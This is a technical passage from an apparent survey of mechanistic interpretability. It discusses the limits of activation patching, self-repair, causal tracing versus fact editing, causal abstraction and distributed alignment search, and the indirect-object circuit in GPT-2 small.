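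Counterfactuals are at the top, and concern what would have happened in one particular case. For example, if a model has just completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", we can ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activation from the Colosseum prompt. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching alone can't answer this, because we also need a causal model that specifies which other factors to hold fixed.

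The third rung, counterfactuals, seems to fit neural networks less well than the other two. Counterfactuals about a patient are difficult because nobody can repeat the same day without the drug. Researchers can run a network with fixed weights on the same prompt as often as they like, changing one activation and keeping everything computed before it the same. This appears to answer the narrow question about layer 5 directly, and Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Their objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept. To say what the model would have answered if it had represented the tower as Italian, we first need to know which activations represent a landmark's country, and patching one layer doesn't establish that.

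Researchers already use the ladder to teach the subject. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, use the same three levels, but they describe the highest as the question of what would happen under different mechanisms, which is broader than a question about one activation on one prompt.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether papers in the field claim more than their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the wording of 53.5% could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. A typical example is a patching result that a paper describes as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting claims whose only problem was a definite article or a conventional verb. Language models labelled the claims, with only moderate agreement between them, and the study took sentences at face value even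 where a paper qualified them elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers might misunderstand the wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

Regardless of these disagreements, an intervention measures the effect of a particular replacement on a chosen metric for the inputs tested. Zhang and Nanda's experiments with John and Mary show how much the choice of replacement matters. When they corrupted only the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads that copy the name into the answer. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method they tried found all three. Both results are correct for the same model, but a paper that reported only the first would have left out most of these heads.

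## When do interventions mislead?

An intervention measures what happens when researchers replace part of a network, but they usually want to know what that part does normally. Interventions can mislead them in at least four ways. Later layers can make up for a missing part, and the replacement can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Researchers can detect and partly correct for both problems. The other two limit what an experiment can show even when its measurements are accurate. The place where a patch restores the network's recall of a fact may be a poor place to edit that fact, and experiments that change one part at a time can miss causes that act together.

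### When later layers compensate

An attention layer can help predict the right token in two ways. It can raise the token's logit directly by writing to the residual stream (its direct effect), or it can supply information that later layers use. Ablation removes both contributions, so we would expect it to do at least as much damage as removing the direct effect alone.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit by more than it normally does. They named this the Hydra effect. Some later MLP layers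 that normally push the answer's logit down also did so by less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Two kinds of compensation can produce the same ablation result through different mechanisms. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit. In one network, a later backup head becomes more active when A is ablated. In another, a later neuron normally erases 70% of what A writes. In both networks, ablating A could lower the logit by only 0.6.

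| Contribution to the logit | Backup, intact | Backup, A removed | Erasure, intact | Erasure, A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later component | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 0.6 in both networks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

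$$-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$$

Ablation badly understates what A was doing in the network with the backup. In the network with the erasing neuron, 0.6 is a fair measure of A's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it. Researchers can only tell the two networks apart by checking what the later component was doing before the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text rather than a narrow task. The repair was incomplete on average and very noisy. The rest of the model might barely compensate for a head's removal on one token and overcompensate on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. The neurons responsible also varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

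Some of the repair has nothing to do with backup parts. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is amplified. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right token's logit as

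$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A rescaling of just 2% hides more than half of the head's contribution. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

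Researchers had suspected that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda also began by assuming that self-repair was a learned behavior. After finding the LayerNorm effect, they warned that many cases might be side effects of pushing a model into unusual states.

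Most circuit research arguably remains valid despite self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for an ablated component and makes it look less important than it is. A circuit search only has to decide whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones stand out. This argument works well for the main parts of a circuit, but not for borderline components or for tasks where the repair is complete. Researchers can reduce the problem by freezing LayerNorm, patching single paths or avoiding zero ablation. They can also freeze all the later components to recover a head's direct effect, but this leaves out the head's effect through those components.

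*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how common such corrections are, using intact networks. It compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern, and neither did GPT-2, the model used in many classic patching experiments.

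These corrections also respond to interventions. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, some layers began to write in the direction of what was missing. They caution that this second response may be a separate self-repair mechanism, so their count measures how common erasure is in normal operation, not how often ablation misleads. The count does mean that results about compensation in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

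### When the replacement is unnatural

Patching with real activations can still produce unrealistic ones. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from an activation at (1, 0) and the second from one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen with any convex shape except a box aligned with the axes.

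Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered activations were from natural ones in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a learned form of patching that searches for the directions carrying a chosen variable. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. If later layers don't use the unnatural part of an activation, it can't affect the output, although it may still matter to a claim about the steps in between.

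The harmful cases are those where the unnatural part activates something that is otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network that takes four numbers, passes them through three ReLU neurons and assigns the input to class A if the neurons' sum is positive. The natural activations are

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The third neuron computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, which is never positive on these four, so it doesn't affect the network's normal outputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which changes the network's output to A. This change comes entirely from the third neuron, the only active one, which now has a value of 0.5. Because no natural input activates that neuron, the changed output is misleading evidence that this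 direction carries the class.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving such activations back to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In this example, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network no longer assigns to A, and they conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural part. But the network may not handle a mixture of natural activations normally either. This point is the exact average of the two class A activations, yet all three neurons are inactive on it.

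An unnatural activation can also have no effect in the contexts researchers test but change the model's answer in others. Researchers can't check every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the resulting activations are from natural ones. For learned patching, they add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended meaning. On an artificial task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Smaller distances also correlated with better results when they applied the learned directions to classes left out of training.

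They admit that they have no general test for harmful cases and that smaller distances only reduce the risk. Their harmful examples are all artificial, so it remains unclear how often the problem produces a false conclusion about a language model. (A related problem, the subspace illusion, affects claims that a network runs a particular algorithm.)

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, concentrate on the damage that a replacement causes. Ablation deletes information about the prompt, which is what researchers want to measure, but the new value can also "spoof" the later layers by making them treat the prompt as a different one, or by giving them contradictory information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

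$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from the replacement value.

Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large when they tested GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling from a random prompt. But it did 88.9% as much as resampling from a matched prompt with different names. This is good evidence for the advice to swap tokens where a suitable pair of prompts exists. Optimal ablation is most useful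 for tasks without such a pair.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the method among its ways of searching for circuits. The replacement value matters even more in circuit searches because researchers ablate many components at once. However, the formula doesn't keep $a^*$ close to a natural activation, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain. The method could also make self-repair worse. If a constant activates a backup head, the search for $a^*$ will favour that constant, because the backup reduces the damage.

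### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often want to locate a fact in a model so that they can change it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, introduced causal tracing for this purpose. Causal tracing is activation patching with noise, which Zhang and Nanda later tested. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and the team edited the weights of one such layer to give the model a new fact.

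Some critics question how precisely causal tracing locates anything. Li and Janson repeated it on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noise. The average probability the model gave the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, so some information about the subject had survived the noise.

Li and Janson also compared the constant with noise by restoring five attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise had made the important layers look less important and the unimportant ones look more important, an error that researchers can correct.

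Causal tracing can mislead when it is used to choose which layer of a model to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the results with causal tracing. Tracing gave no useful guidance on which MLP layer to edit when they wanted to replace one fact with another. It did help with one of the other kinds of edit they tried, but even there the layer they edited predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

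This can happen because the two experiments test different things. Tracing damages the input and tests which activations can restore the original answer, while editing leaves the input intact and tests which weights can be changed to produce a new answer. Suppose layer 20 writes "Paris" to the residual stream with a strength of 3. An edit that makes layer 10 write "Rome" with a strength of 8 may well succeed, since the contributions add up, even if layer 10 had no role in recalling the original fact.

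The finding therefore counts against using tracing to choose where to edit, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the model recalls the fact. Likewise, a successful edit at layer 10 is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Finding out where to edit requires trying edits at several layers and comparing the results.

### Causes that act together

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller argues that interpretability experiments inherit two problems from the counterfactual theory of causation, on which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. The theory misses causes when either of two would have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. Reasoning along a chain of causes is also risky, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C.

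Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3.0 logits. Two heads each add 2.0 to this difference, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0. If we remove either head, the difference falls to 1.0 and the model still answers "Mary". If we remove both, it falls to −1.0 and the model answers "John". A researcher who removes one head at a time and looks only at the answer would conclude that neither head matters. The logit difference reveals both, which is a reason to prefer it. But it only helps with parts that add separately to the output. If the two heads instead feed an OR gate earlier in the network, removing either one leaves the gate on and the logits unchanged.

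Overdetermination is easy to confuse with self-repair, but the remedy for self-repair doesn't work on it. A backup head is inactive until the main head is removed, so freezing the backup at its normal value first reveals the main head's effect. With an OR gate, both inputs are active from the start, so freezing one at its normal value keeps the gate on, and removing the other still does nothing. McGrath and colleagues ask which part is responsible for an answer when another would have compensated for its loss, and suggest that theories of "actual causality", which deal with the causes of particular events, may help.

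They also give a simple example of a misleading chain, though they use it to explain erasure. A component has the value $x$, a later one computes $-x$, and the output is their sum:

$$y = x + (-x) = 0$$

Changing $x$ never affects the output, because the second component always cancels it. But each link passes when tested separately. If $x$ changes from 3 to 5, the second component changes from −3 to −5. If we set the second component to 0 while $x$ is 3, the output changes from 0 to 3. A circuit diagram based on these tests would therefore run from the first component through the second to the output.

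Cancellation can also make an irrelevant part look important. Grant and colleagues describe a network that computes $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$ and answers according to the sign. On natural inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the answer. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and a total of 1, while another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and a total of −1. If we copy only $h_2$ from the second into the first, we get (1, 3, 1, 1), whose total is −1. The patch changes the answer to the second input's answer, even though $h_2$ does not affect the network's answer on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

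Researchers can find some overdetermined causes, including the inputs of an OR gate, by patching clean values into a corrupted run. Otherwise they have to remove parts in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers can test every pair in a model of that size, but they cannot test every large group, or exhaustively test the much larger models in current use. Removing more parts at once can also move the network's activations further from their natural values, so a test for overdetermination may be more likely to produce spoofing.

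## Can interventions prove that a network runs a given algorithm?

Patching can show that a component affects an answer, but researchers often want to make the stronger claim that the network follows particular steps to reach it. Two programs can follow different steps and still produce the same output for every input. For example, to add three numbers, one program might start by adding the first two and another by adding the last two. To tell them apart, we have to compare their intermediate values.

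Causal abstraction is a theory of what this comparison requires. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones, and match each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same output as making the matching change in the network.

### Swapping a stored sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network stores $x + y$ at one location, $L_1$, stores $z$ at another, and then adds the two. To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at $L_1$ with the one from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, $L_1$ now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 2 = 3, so the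 network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

Other outputs would suggest that $L_1$ stores something else:

| What $L_1$ stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. Researchers make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives them an exact prediction:

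$$N_{L_1 \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source input, $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm and $S$ is the algorithm's variable for $x + y$.

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, and therefore a million pairs of base and source. If the equation holds for all of them, and a similar one holds for the location of $z$, the experiment proves that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Nobody can list every prompt for a language model, so researchers instead report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

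The test can also distinguish between trained models. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two models trained on a difficult logical inference task. A model based on BERT, which answered about 88% of the test questions correctly, partly followed the algorithm that had generated the correct answers. The other model answered 46% correctly and showed no sign of the algorithm.

### Learning what to swap

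A network may spread a variable across neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose two neurons hold $s + 2z$ and $2s - z$, where $s$ is the sum of the first two digits, and the network outputs 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.2 times the second, which equals $s + z$. The base input gives activations (9, 3) and the source gives (21, 12). Replacing only $s$ should give 12, because the source has $s = 9$ and the base has $z = 3$. Swapping only the first neuron gives 13.2, swapping only the second gives 7.8, and swapping both gives 15. To get 12, we have to swap the component along the direction (1, 2), which carries $s$, and keep the base's component along (2, −1), which carries $z$. The activations become (15, 15), and the output is 12.

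Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such directions. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, the swap produces

$$h_b + R^\top (R\,h_s - R\,h_b)$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation takes its value along these directions from the source and keeps everything else from the base. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

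In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used DAS on a real version of the addition example. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested seven algorithms at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. Between those layers, the algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers did better than those that start with another pair, but it matched the model on only some inputs.

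The only algorithm with perfect accuracy at every layer computes the total in a single step and outputs it. This explains little, because it only requires a subspace large enough that swapping it produces the source input's answer. A high IIA can therefore mean that the hypothesis is right or that it explains very little. Pîslar and colleagues suggest letting the algorithm vary with the input and reporting both its accuracy and how many inputs it explains.

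Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should change nothing if the hypothesis is true. If $L_1$ stores only $x + y$, then its activation on (0, 3, 7) should work just as well for (1, 2, 3), because the first two digits add up to 3 in both. Researchers make every such swap the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and check whether performance drops. A vague hypothesis has an advantage here too, because if it treats every detail of the input as important, it allows no swaps between different inputs and can't fail.

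### A pathway that is normally inactive

DAS looks for directions that produce the right output, and it may find some that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network that copies its input $x$. The network has three hidden values and computes

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$$

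The signal travels through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected. They call $h_2$ dormant because it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it were nonzero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. The disconnected value supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant one passes it to the output. This direction looks as good as $h_3$ if we judge only by the output.

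Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. According to earlier circuit work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to pick a name, and the MLP layer between them contributes little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP layer that seemed to carry the variable. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell on average after each patch, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

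| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

This MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with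 an even stronger effect.

Makelov and colleagues' results may also explain why editing a fact can work at a layer that doesn't store it. They showed that a common method of editing weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, which can work through a dormant pathway. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits had almost no effect.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

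In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should be able to find.

They first apply Makelov and colleagues' test to $h_3$, the correct direction in the small network. Removing the part of $h_3$ that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion too.

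The figure of 20% depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But rescaling the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. At the reduced lengths, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the correct direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels are somewhat artificial here, since rotating the hidden values would let the illusory direction take the role of $h_3$.

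The dispute over GPT-2 is mainly about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues reproduced the accuracies, about 4% for the MLP direction and 70% for the residual stream, and interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything. They object that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues' original paper gives the usual defence of the logit difference, that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own. But 4% is still poor evidence that the direction carries the variable.

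Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way can overfit, and it only has to support the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used different names, objects and sentence templates for training and testing.

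Both groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree on whether a pathway counts if no ordinary input activates it. Such a pathway could matter to someone who wants to control the model, because intervening along it changes the output. But a pathway that stays inactive on every input can't be a step in the algorithm the network runs.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the table above, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that such results are common. On one benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state.

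They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole activation moves the output by 4 and patching one direction moves it by 10, patching the rest must move it back by about 6. The larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training objective for DAS, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the effect of intervening just before the output fell from far above that target to close to it, across fourteen models. They also found that DAS trained the usual way had effects at some locations inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect. They recommend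 reporting the result of patching the whole state as a reference, because it involves no training.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS can only rotate a layer's activations before making a swap, so it is limited to linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible map and proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it:

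- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why a sufficiently flexible map makes the result uninformative. Suppose a network keeps its three digits separate until the last layer. Its activations still contain all three, so the map can compute the sum of the first two even though the network hasn't stored it. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network output 12, so the network passes the test even though the map did the addition.

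The experiments go further than the proof, because they include networks that can't do the task. In one, a small untrained network reached over 80% IIA on the task of judging whether two comparisons have the same result. In another, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for choosing the right name, using Pythia language models. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the method also aligned the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million. It aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size.

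In practice, though, the method didn't work for every algorithm. On the comparison task, one algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for that algorithm.

### Criticism from one of the developers

Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who helped write both the 2021 paper on interchange interventions and the reply to Makelov and colleagues, made several of these criticisms himself in 2026. Researchers usually don't know where a model stores a variable, so they search nearly every layer and position, and the more they search, the more likely they are to find something spurious. The learned methods can also find structure in random networks, which he considers perhaps their most serious risk. With large enough activations, a powerful method is almost certain to find a direction that correlates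 with whatever researchers are looking for.

He also worries about how researchers choose input pairs. To find a model's intermediate sum, they might swap between "2 × (3 + 5)" and "3 × (2 + 1)", which have the same form. It's less clear what to do with "(1 + 2) × (3 + 5)", and leaving out such cases can favour the hypothesis. On the dispute over illusions, Potts still holds that the structure is mathematically real, but concedes that it may not be relevant.

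Potts doesn't think these problems put interpretability in worse shape than the rest of AI. He thinks its researchers worry about their methods more than researchers in any other area, partly because they are still working out their goals, and that researchers elsewhere should worry more about their methods too. His example is post-training, the stage of development after a model's initial training on text, where some reports attributed apparent breakthroughs to contaminated data but researchers didn't declare a crisis. The comparison is a fair defence of the attitude in interpretability, but it doesn't make any particular result more reliable. The controls that came out of this self-criticism do more to make results reliable, and Potts and his co-authors have compared DAS with random baselines since their earliest work on it.

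### Can the method be repaired?

The simplest fix is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while their most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This is encouraging, but researchers have mostly looked with linear maps, which would miss non-linear storage. Linear maps aren't fully reliable either. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights was linear, and in Sutter and colleagues' tests a linear map was sometimes more accurate than the network itself.

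Researchers could instead report how complex a map has to be before it succeeds. In the same Pythia model, a map with eight layers worked throughout training, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. This change shows that the information in the model became easier to use. But nobody knows how much more accurate a map should be to justify an extra layer. Researchers who used probes argued about the same question years earlier and never settled it.

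Testing on new inputs is more demanding if they differ enough from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when the sentences used names absent from training. Potts considers such tests the best defence against spurious results, but doubts that they fully answer Sutter and colleagues' proof. He notes that a method trained on every relevant example leaves nothing to test it on. Such tests also don't rule out a dormant pathway, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names and templates.

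One control, also used for sparse autoencoders, is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. It is easy to run and catches the worst failures. If the search scores just as well on the untrained copy, the result is not evidence about what training produced. A result should at least pass this control, but passing shows only that training affected the score, not that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes.

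Even a perfect score wouldn't prove which algorithm the network runs, because other algorithms may score just as well on the same swaps. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention may distinguish two algorithms that gave the same results under all the earlier kinds.

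The residual stream direction in GPT-2 shows what these checks can support. It is linear, it works on new names and templates, and patching the whole stream has a large effect at the same place. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction from the later heads' attention, without using DAS, and it closely matched the learned one (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). They then confirmed that the earlier heads write to the learned direction. This is strong evidence that GPT-2 represents the position of the repeated name and uses it to choose an answer, but this position is only one variable in an algorithm with several steps.

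## What is the best evidence for circuits?

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, traces a circuit through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The team claims that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule, and one step involves the position of the repeated name. The task has become one of the most studied in the field.

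### The indirect-object circuit

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. The table follows the example sentence and lists the classes roughly in the order information passes through them.

| Class | Active at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | The word before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Where "John" appeared before |
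| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Where "John" appeared before |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | A higher score for "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

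The subject-inhibition, or S-inhibition, heads connect the heads that detect the repetition to the name movers, the heads that produce the answer. A head's attention to an earlier token depends on how well the current position's query vector matches that token's key vector. The S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream at the final "to", where the name movers' queries are computed. This makes the queries match "John" less well, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

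The team found these classes by working backwards from the output with path patching. The name movers are the three heads, in layers 9 and 10, with the largest positive direct effect on the answer. To check that they copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at each name, applied the head's fixed matrices to it and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is better evidence than the attention pattern alone because it tests the head's output as well as where it attends.

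Further patching showed that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on where the repeated name is, and that the name itself hardly matters at this stage. When the team replaced these heads' output with their output on sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

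Two classes of heads do not fit the simple rule. The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, and the team speculates that they reduce the loss from mistakes during training by making the model less confident. The team found the backup name movers when it removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had compensated. Such self-repair complicates ablation in general.

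### Is the circuit faithful, complete and minimal?

The team tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. This preserves the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The right name's logit was higher than the other name's by an average of 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance on this measure. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran the published circuit on new prompts in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, and its answer matched the full model's 99% of the time.

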